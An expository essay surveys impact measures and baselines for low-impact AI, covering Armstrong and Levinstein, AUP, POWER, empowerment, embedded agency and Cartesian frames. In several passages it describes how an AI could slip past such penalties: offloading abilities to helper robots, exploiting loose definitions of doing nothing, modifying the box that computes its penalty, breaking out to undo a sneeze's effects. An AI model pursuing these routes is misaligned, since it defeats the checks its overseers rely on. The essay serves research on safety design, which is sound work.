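Armstrong and Levinstein's 2017 paper on low impact contains a measure that doesn't refer to any agent. The designer lists billions of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalises departures from their values in the comparison world. Naiff and Goel give one way to write this "twenty billion questions" measure:

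$$D = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i \big|\phi_i(s_t) - \phi_i(s'_t)\big|\Big]$$

Each $\phi_i$ expresses one of the listed facts as a number. With the inaction baseline, a change counts equally whether it comes from A, from SA or from a boulder that A set rolling.

But such a measure doesn't register power until someone uses it. A warehouse full of idle robots barely affects the air pressure in Dhaka, or nearly anything else on the list, until the robots start moving. Naiff and Goel think gaining power would undermine this measure less than it undermines reachability, but it would still make the agent more capable of large changes.

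Someone also has to decide which facts matter. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's example of an AI that slightly unbalances the Earth, which shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If we measured impact by how much mass moves, killing everyone would count as trivial by comparison. Counting an agent's options was attractive partly because it seemed to need less of this judgement.

AUP could also count the ability to press the red button no matter who has it. That would include people's abilities, because AUP's formula, as a commenter on the illustrated post pointed out, doesn't distinguish people from subagents. Without the formula's baseline term, the agent would have a reason to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goals. An inaction baseline would remove the penalty for abilities that people would have gained anyway, but not the penalty for teaching someone a new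 skill. The commenter compared this with deciding whether Alice and Bob are responsible when their son Carl breaks a vase, which depends partly on Carl's age. Another commenter called responsibility a red herring.

A similar disagreement appears in the comments on Vika's post about baselines. Koen Holtman wanted models that include the power of at least two agents. Turner thought it should be enough for an AI not to gain much power for itself. The corridor is a counterexample to Turner's view if "for itself" means $V^A_R$, because A's measured power stays at 0.43 while the robot it built has the abilities the penalty was meant to keep A from having.

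### The same test for POWER, empowerment and human power

Armstrong's posts don't cover these measures, but we can apply the same test to their definitions by asking whether the score changes when an ability moves from the agent to something it made.

Suppose the farm robot is in the yard and can choose between two corners, while a helper it built is in the lane with four fields ahead. An outcome now consists of a corner and a field, so there are eight possible outcomes. Each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the robot can see where the helper ends up.

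| The helper | Robot's POWER | Robot's empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| doesn't exist | 2/3 | 1 bit |
| takes the robot's orders | 8/9 | 3 bits |
| goes to a field fixed by its program | 2/3 | 1 bit |
| picks a field at random | 0.58 | 1 bit |

The robot has the scores in the second row while it can still choose the helper's destination. Once that choice is fixed, its POWER and empowerment fall to what they would be if it had built nothing. A helper that picks its destination at random even lowers the robot's POWER, because the robot has less control over the outcome.

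This matters to anyone who uses POWER or empowerment to monitor a running system, because an AI can score lower just after starting several independent programs than it did before. It doesn't affect the power-seeking theorems, which compare the options open to an agent before it acts, including the option of building a helper.

Optimisation power passes the test if the default comes from a world without the helper. If the default is random actions from the start, getting any robot to field $g_1$ still scores 3.58 bits. But if we reset the default to "the robot does nothing from now on" when the helper is already on its way to $g_1$, the default probability that a robot reaches $g_1$ becomes 1 and the score is 0. The stepwise inaction baseline fails in the same way.

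Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power does better because it depends on whether people can attain their goals, not on which machine helps or hinders them. If the robot that follows 90% of vase requests hands the job to an equally reliable helper, the person's power stays at 0.70 bits. If the helper always uses the shelf, it falls to 0. However, the world model has to predict the helper correctly.

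The result also depends on which goals are listed. Suppose the AI has handed its work to a helper that the person's pause button doesn't stop. If the list includes "the AI is paused", the measure still counts that as a goal the person can achieve, but if it includes "the work has stopped" instead, the button no longer adds to what the person can achieve.

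## Which baselines can still be defined when the agent is part of the modelled world?

A helper robot blurs the line between an agent and its surroundings, but that line is already vague for a physical machine. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain why with two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so the game is a function from button presses to pictures. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, and her choice is part of that world.

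Almost every measure so far treats its agent like Alexei, who is separate from his environment. Emmy is an embedded agent, and Demski and Garrabrant list four ways her position differs from his. She has no fixed input and output channels, she is smaller than the world she has to model, she can think about herself and change herself, and she is made of the same kinds of parts as everything else.

Each of these removes something that a baseline relied on. Without fixed output channels, there is no complete list of actions. For example, leaning on a radiator until its circuits misfire is an action a robot can take, even if nobody listed it. An agent smaller than its world can't run the perfect simulator that Krakovna's team used to calculate the effects of the null action, because the simulator would have to simulate the agent, and therefore itself. If the agent is made of ordinary parts, so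 is whatever calculates its impact penalty. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein warn against defining the penalty as the output of a particular box, since the AI could modify the box.

People who write down an MDP avoid these problems because they are outside the model. They can leave a gap in it for the agent and try different agents there. Demski and Garrabrant call making that gap "most of the work".

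### What is a robot doing when it does nothing?

When the robot is part of the modelled world, "had the robot done nothing" can mean that it sent no commands to its motors, that its controller had no power, or that it was absent. Suppose the robot beside the conveyor belt shares a 500-watt supply with the belt, which needs 450 watts. If the robot sends no commands, its idle controller still takes 60 watts before the belt gets any, so the belt stalls and the vase stays on it. If we cut the power to the controller, the belt carries the vase off the end, where it lands against the parked robot and survives. If we take the robot away, the vase hits the floor and breaks.

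In an MDP, the modeller stipulates what the null action does. The designer of a real robot can try to do the same, but a loose definition lets the robot influence the world while counting as inactive. Armstrong discussed an early kind of impact penalty in *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012). In the comments, Yudkowsky objected that an AI with a privileged null action would always take it, then influence the world through whatever the definition left open, such as the radiation from its circuits or the timing of its display. Two controllers that send no motor commands can still run different calculations and emit different radio noise. If both count as doing nothing, the AI can pick whichever serves its goal without a penalty. A definition that fixed the state of every transistor would close this gap, but then any thinking would count as a departure from the baseline.

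### An action the agent knows it won't take

Suppose the designer has settled on an exact idle routine. A robot that knows its own program may also know that it is about to lift the vase, so it gives idling a probability of zero. Conditioning on idling then fails:

$$P(\text{breaks} \mid \text{idle}) = \frac{P(\text{breaks and idle})}{P(\text{idle})} = \frac{0}{0}$$

Intervening on the robot's choice would avoid the division, but this again requires a model with an agent-shaped hole, where that choice is a separate part we can override.

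Treating the comparison as a logical "if A, then B" doesn't work either, because such a statement counts as true whenever A is false. Demski and Garrabrant show how this can mislead an agent choosing between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note. The agent searches for proofs about what it would get from each choice, and takes the five only if it finds a proof that the five is better. Let P be the statement "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0". If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the five. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second half, because the agent doesn't take the ten. A proof of P would therefore make P true. By Löb's theorem, if we can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, we can prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

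A baseline can fail in the same way. If a robot always takes some action, the statement "If I had done nothing, the warehouse would have burned down" is true of it in this logical sense. A measure that uses the burned-down warehouse as its baseline would then rate almost any action as harmless.

A little uncertainty about the action makes the division possible, but the answer can still be misleading. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly because it would be malfunctioning in that case. Similarly, if the robot would stand idle only when its wiring was on fire, conditioning on idleness gives a comparison world in which the wiring is on fire.

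The designer could instead make the robot idle at random from time to time, so that it learns what really happens when it does nothing. This works only if the robot can't predict when it will idle, since otherwise it could treat those occasions as a special case. Idling would also let some vases break, and a robot driving on a winding road would sometimes let go of the wheel.

### The event that the AI never starts

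Armstrong and Levinstein avoid these difficulties by choosing an event outside the machine. The signal that starts their AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. If $X$ is the event that the signal gets through, the comparison world is the world given $\neg X$ (not $X$). Defining it requires a world model in which we can find the wire, but no list of actions or account of an idle controller. The gas also gives $\neg X$ a probability above zero, whatever the AI's program.

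The quality of this baseline depends on what else could stop the signal. Suppose the gas blocks it one time in a million and a power cut blocks it one time in 10,000. If we condition on the AI not starting, there is a 99% chance that the power is out, so the baseline mostly describes a world with a power cut. If we instead intervene to block the signal, the chance of a power cut stays at one in 10,000. A gas that blocks the signal more often brings the two results closer together. If it does so one time in 100, the chance of a power cut given a failed start falls to about 1%, but the AI then fails to start one time in 100.

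A baseline in which the AI never runs is harder to arrange than one in which it doesn't run on a given day. Armstrong and Levinstein note that people who see the signal fail will probably doubt their estimate of the odds and try again. Suppose they would try five times, and the gas blocks each attempt independently with probability 1/100. The probability that it blocks all five is one in 10 billion. If a fire destroys the machine with probability one in 100,000, then a fire is a far more likely reason than the gas for the AI never running. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that other methods could make the AI ignore later attempts to start it, but they don't work these out.

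They also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people outside can't tell whether it is running. This ensures that any visible difference between the two worlds comes from the AI's decisions and not from people knowing that it is active. The box isn't meant to stop the AI from acting.

A related idea leaves the machine on and removes only its influence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) discusses a "Scientist AI", which would estimate the probabilities of events instead of pursuing goals. People could ask it how likely something would be if its answer had no effect, for example because somebody deleted it immediately. This requires a boundary only around the output. However, if the supposition contradicts the training data, the conditional probability is undefined again and any answer could seem valid. This may happen if people suppose that nobody read last year's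 answers but the data show people acting on them. Supposing that nobody will read tomorrow's answer may avoid the problem.

### When are two worlds the same apart from the agent?

Once we have worlds with and without the AI, we need to compare them. Armstrong asked in 2012 what could make a world without the AI "the same" as a world with it.

In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a master AI's only action is to write the program for another AI, the disciple. The program travels down a wire, and a random event occasionally erases it. Before sending the program, the master predicts the future with and without the disciple. Both futures are still possible at that point, so no evidence contradicts either.

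Adding up the differences in probability between the two predictions over all possible worlds gives a total of about 2, the maximum, whether the disciple makes one paperclip or covers the planet in them. This happens because every world either contains a working disciple or doesn't, so its probability is close to zero in one of the two predictions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions is infinite for the same reason.

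A world without the robot may have no counterpart that is "the same apart from the robot". If a robot rescues every vase, no possible world contains both the robot and a broken vase, so a robot-free world with a broken vase has no match.

Armstrong's main suggestion is coarse-graining, the idea behind the "twenty billion questions" measure. Worlds count as one if they give very similar results on a long list of measurements. Armstrong and Levinstein's own version of the penalty compares the probabilities of those results:

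$$R = \max_v \big|P(V = v \mid X) - P(V = v \mid \neg X)\big|$$

where $V$ is the list of results and $v$ one possible set of them. Suppose the list contains only a county's electricity use, recorded as "normal" or "abnormal". If it is normal with probability 0.97 without the AI and 0.96 with it, $R$ is 0.01.

The list of facts has to leave out any that are too directly connected with the AI. The AI's own electricity use, for example, would reveal whether it was running. The county's total use is acceptable if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation, but not if the AI uses half the county's electricity. So the designer still draws a boundary around the agent by deciding which facts are too close to it.

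In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013), Armstrong compares only the future part of each world, so worlds with different pasts can count as the same. The blocked wire then makes no difference by itself, but an AI that is still running during the period under comparison does.

Other proposals avoid matching worlds at all. One compares only the shapes of the two distributions, such as their spread and number of peaks. It can't distinguish a forecast that gives the vase a 90% chance of surviving from one that gives it a 90% chance of breaking, because both have the same shape. Another measures impact by how detectable the AI would be, for instance 50 years later. The more data an ideal observer needs before the evidence favours either the AI's presence or its absence by ten to one, the lower the impact. Armstrong and Levinstein measure the amount of data required because an observer with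 all the data might always be able to tell.

### Hurricanes and sneezes

Small disturbances can grow, so even an idle computer may eventually change the weather. Yudkowsky argued in the comments that an AI with a coarse-grained penalty would use enormous power to force the world back onto its original path. In his example, someone sneezes when reading the AI's answer, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI then breaks out of its box and destroys Florida, imitating the hurricane as closely as it can.

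The researcher Paul Christiano replied that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs, and that the AI usually can't predict which way a disturbance will go. In his model, a hurricane depends on whether an odd or even number of events occur, and the sneeze is one of those events. If the AI is 90% sure about each of ten other, independent events, the sneeze changes the AI's probability of a hurricane by $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 percentage points. With 100 other events, the change is about two in ten billion.

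This deals with effects that the AI can't foresee. In another commenter's example of an effect it could foresee, the AI's answer proves a theorem, the theorem leads to a new energy technology, and the technology transforms the economy. Even the protection against chaos gets weaker as the AI gets better at prediction. Lindner and colleagues warn that in a chaotic environment an AI that can predict the detailed consequences of its actions will have more reason to do nothing. They add that an advanced AI may benefit from changing how it represents the world, in which case the designer no longer controls the coarse-graining.

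Christiano's own, much narrower proposal counts only what happens outside a sealed box during the next hour. Halfway through that hour, people destroy everything in the box except one stored answer, which they read only after the hour ends. Yudkowsky questioned whether the impact measure added any safety beyond what the short horizon and small output already provided. Christiano answered that it would discourage the AI from breaking out during the hour. He doubted that anyone could define low impact in a way that let an AI do much useful work.

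### Forgetting the agent but nothing else

One default distribution for measuring optimisation power is what an observer would expect if there were no optimiser. Abram Demski argues in *Meaning and Agency* (2023) that constructing it requires an artificial kind of forgetting.

The argument uses Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. One possible default is that the friend chooses at random at each junction. If there are ten junctions with three exits each, and only one of the $3^{10} = 59,049$ routes leads to the airport, arriving scores about 16 bits under this default. But if you are 99% sure that your friend will get you there, arriving scores 0.01 bits under your actual beliefs.

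To get from the second default to the first, you have to forget that your friend is trying to reach the airport, while remembering the roads, the car and where the airport is. It isn't obvious what else to forget, since the tank may be full and your suitcase may be in the boot because your friend was planning the trip. Demski thinks that any general procedure for this would need an "agency detector", because we have to identify an agent before we can forget it selectively. If so, we can use the default distribution to check whether something we have already picked out is an agent, but not to find agents in the first place.

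One commenter found the operation less strange, since people often judge a friend's competence by imagining a typical person in the same position. Demski agreed that it is often clear what to do, but doubted that there was a satisfying mathematical version without an agent detector. The commenter preferred to compare the path a system takes with all the paths it could have taken, which avoids removing the agent but requires assigning weights to the paths.

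Both also discussed Alex Flint's approach, which looks for systems that tend to reach the same small set of states from many starting points. Demski read it as a study of the whole system with no comparison step, and agreed that it avoids the unnatural baseline.

Demski's own proposal uses the observer's honest beliefs, with nothing forgotten. Suppose Alice and Bob both think a coin is equally likely to land either way, and then Bob looks at it. If Alice would adopt Bob's probability on learning it, she endorses his belief:

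$$P_A\big(\text{heads} \mid \text{“}P_B(\text{heads}) = p\text{”}\big) = p$$

He extends this to choices. Alice sees Bob as an agent with a certain goal if, after learning what Bob chose, she would choose the same thing to pursue that goal. The baseline is what Alice believes before she learns Bob's choice.

Under this definition, Alice may not see Bob as an agent if she is better at the task than he is, as one reader pointed out about chess. Demski suggests judging weaker agents from the viewpoint of an observer with less time or computing power. The definition also gives a yes-or-no answer instead of a number of bits. Demski hoped to rank agents by whose advice Alice would still follow after hearing from the other, but a commenter found a counterexample. Three advisers tell Alice about a hidden coin. The first is wrong a quarter of the time, the second is wrong one time in 100, and the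 third reports only whether the second is wrong. Alice follows the second over the first and the first over the third, but when the third reports a mistake, she stops following the second.

### When others act on a prediction

So far, the rest of the world has responded only to what the agent does, but people can also respond to what they expect it to do. Suppose the warehouse owner reads the robot's program each morning before loading the belt. The owner loads glass vases if the program makes the robot rescue vases, and otherwise loads plastic ones, which survive a fall.

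The robot rescues a glass vase. If we change only its action, the vase falls and breaks, so the robot prevented a breakage. If we change its program, the owner loads a plastic vase instead, and nothing breaks with either program. Both comparisons are correct, and "had the robot done nothing" could refer to either.

*Embedded Agency* quantifies the difference with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. Suppose Bob knows that Alice shows low cards and hides high ones.

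| What Alice does with a low card | Bob's probability that it is high | Alice's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shows it | 0 | $0 |
| Hides it just this once | 1 | $1 |
| Hides it because she never shows any card | 1/2 | $0.25 |

Showing the card therefore saves Alice a dollar if we change her action, and 25 cents if we change her policy. Her policy also affects games in which she draws a high card. Averaged over both kinds of card, showing only low ones costs her 50 cents, and never showing any costs her 25 cents.

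Experiments with random actions can't replace the policy comparison. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can predict what the applicant would do. The interviewer may not foresee a single random theft, or may excuse it as an anomaly, but won't hire a habitual thief. Similarly, making a robot idle without warning shows what happens when its owner expects it to work, but not what the owner would do with a robot known to be idle.

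Predictions about an agent can affect even baselines that start before the agent does. If the owner padded the floor months ago because the robot's program looked clumsy, the padding is part of both the starting state and the world in which the robot never starts. The program has then helped shape both of the baselines we use to judge it.

### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent could predict its own actions in the same way as everything else, rather than giving them special treatment. The usual starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It isn't computable, so nobody could run it, and it is outside its environment, like Alexei.

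Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant called joint AIXI, which treats its actions and observations as a single sequence with a common explanation. Its prediction of what happens if it does nothing is then an ordinary conditional probability. But the action is now also evidence, because hypotheses that predicted it gain weight. Suppose a robot thinks a conveyor belt is equally likely to be running or stopped, and that it would idle 10% of the time if the belt were running and 90% of the time if it were stopped. Conditioning on idling lowers the probability that the belt is running from 0.5 to 0.1, whereas intervening to make the robot idle leaves it at 0.5.

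Wyeth and Hutter also prove that the joint predictor can fail in a very simple environment that copies each action back to the agent. For certain sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the next correct copy does not converge to 1, and the probability it assigns to the whole sequence of copies falls to zero. AIXI's ordinary predictor, which takes the actions as given, always keeps the latter probability above some fixed positive number.

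The bad sequences aren't computable, and the proof assumes that an adversary chooses them. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI's own policy would ever produce one. The predictor assigns some probability to the sequence ending. If we rescale its predictions so that the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to 1, it eventually learns every deterministic environment regardless of the actions. Wyeth and Hutter think this is unlikely to extend to environments with random events, but the question is open. A baseline that relies on the joint predictor can therefore have a definite value without being accurate.

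Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, obtain stronger guarantees by assuming that the agent's hypotheses include the true one. Each hypothesis describes a whole "universe", which contains the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. Under this assumption, predictions converge on the truth and agents can predict one another consistently. They use a mathematical device called a reflective oracle so that the hypotheses can include universes containing such agents. The guarantees cover only predictions of what actually happens, so if a robot never idles, they don't ensure good predictions of what would happen if it did.

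The agents reason evidentially, choosing the action that would be the best news. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of one agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A self-predicting agent expects its copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that a preference for simple universes leads an agent to expect similarities between itself and others, because a universe of similar agents has a shorter description.

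Copies create a problem for impact measures too. Suppose ten copies of a robot each draw 1 kilowatt from a supply that fails above 5 kilowatts. If we make one robot idle and leave the others alone, the remaining nine still overload the supply, so no single robot makes a difference to the blackout. If we instead condition on one robot idling, and the copies always act alike, all ten idle and there is no blackout. This evidential comparison attributes the whole blackout to each robot, even though none could have prevented it alone.

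### Choosing the boundary

Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames make the boundary between the agent and the rest of the world an explicit choice. A frame is a table in which each row is a way the agent could be, each column is a way the rest of the world could be, and each cell is the world that results. The same possible worlds can fit into many frames. In one frame the agent might be a robot's program, and in another it might be the program and the power switch.

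In a frame, "doing nothing" has to be a particular row, so the designer must specify what it means. A frame can also represent the owner who reads the program, if its rows are whole programs. A column can then be an owner who loads glass for some programs and plastic for others. If the rows are only today's movements, the frame can't represent that response. But the frame doesn't determine which boundary to draw or which row to use as the baseline.

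Garrabrant's later paper, *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), offers a test of what an agent may take as given. It represents an agent by dividing the possible worlds according to which option the agent takes. The agent counts as observing a fact only if its choice can't affect whether the fact holds and, when the fact doesn't hold, makes no difference to anything the agent cares about.

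When the owner reads programs, "there is a glass vase on the belt" isn't an observation in this sense, because the robot's program affected whether the vase was glass. Two standard puzzles also fail the test. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor decides whether to fill a box based on what the agent would do on seeing it full, so the agent's choice affects the contents. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor asks the agent for money if a coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, the predictor pays the agent only if the agent would have handed over the money after tails. The agent doesn't control the coin, but the choice it would make after tails affects what it gets after heads.

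To apply the first condition to a baseline, a designer could check whether the agent's choice can affect the facts that define the baseline. As the padded floor shows, the choice can affect those facts even when they were in place before the agent started.

### Which baselines survive?

The table shows how these difficulties affect the main baselines. A baseline marked "relative to a list" has a definite value only after someone has chosen the list.

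| Baseline | Boundary it needs | Can it still be defined? | Does prediction by others break it? | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | A moment in time, and a rule for whether the machine itself counts | Yes | No, but it may include preparations for the agent | The agent resists ordinary change |
| Inaction | A physical account of an idle machine over the whole period | Yes, given that account | It splits, depending on whether others know the agent will idle | The agent may undo its own finished work |
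| Never switched on | An outside event, and a list of facts not tied to the machine | Yes, if the event has some chance of happening | It splits, depending on whether others notice | Any visible success may count as impact |
| Stepwise inaction | An idle machine at every step | Only with a way to override the agent's choice or make it uncertain | Yes, if others have prepared for an agent that keeps working | The agent has no reason to clean up after itself |
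| Goal distribution | A list of outcomes, plus a list of policies to calculate POWER | Relative to those lists | Not the weights, but POWER must then score whole policies | It gives no forecast without evidence about real goals |
| Free choice of actions | A list of actions and a choice of sensor | Relative to that list | Yes, if others respond to how the agent chooses | It counts control that the agent may not know how to use |
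| Default distribution | None for counting outcomes, but a circle around the agent for "without the agent" | By counting, yes; by forgetting, only if we can find the agent | Not when counting, but forgetting can leave others' preparations behind | Counting makes the score depend on the list of outcomes |
| Random policy | A list of actions, and a decision about what to randomise | Relative to that list | It splits, depending on whether others expect random behaviour | It barely distinguishes one capable agent from another |

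The usual definition of empowerment fails here because it varies how often the agent takes each action while holding the effect of each action fixed. If the owner reads the robot's program, a program that rescues half the vases may lead the owner to put a different kind of vase on the belt. The effect of a rescue then depends on how often the robot performs one. We could treat whole programs as the actions instead, but that changes the set of actions and therefore the score.

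A random policy also depends on where we draw the agent's boundary, and different choices can give very different baselines. A robot that sends random commands to its motors flails about, but if its controller's memory is filled with random data, the controller almost certainly crashes and the robot stands still, which is close to the null action.

### Definable but unsafe or useless

A clearly defined baseline can be checked, but it is not necessarily safe to use. The starting state is among the easiest baselines to define, since people could in principle photograph it, but it gave an agent a reason to stop somebody eating their sushi. "The car's computer never started" is also clearly defined, but it may describe a crash if the computer was due to take over from a human driver at speed.

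The never-switched-on baseline can also be too strict to be useful. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that people may report and discuss the mere fact that an AI did something, which could affect economic policy or the future of AI research. If the AI can predict such effects, every penalty weight may either stop it from doing anything useful or leave it free to do harm.

One way round this is to exempt a chosen output from the penalty. A backup system sends a random message if the AI never starts, so any message the AI sends is also possible in the world without it. The penalty then compares the worlds with and without the AI, given the same message. This stops the AI from exerting influence in other ways but doesn't make the message safe.

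A stricter version compares worlds in which people announce that the advice turned out to be good. Suppose the AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and people announce success if that stock beats all the others. Without the AI, a random system would choose the stock and succeed one time in 1,000. The AI can make success much more likely, as long as the world in which it succeeds resembles one in which the random system picked the best stock by chance.

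Armstrong and Levinstein also describe two AIs that together aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each calculates one coordinate and cares only about worlds in which the other never started. In those worlds the laser misses, so giving the right coordinate has little impact. Both are actually running, so the laser hits. This method works only if neither AI finds out about the other. If they were mobile robots that could see each other working, each would have to act as though the other were off while watching it run. Armstrong and Levinstein expect that their behaviour would probably become undefined.
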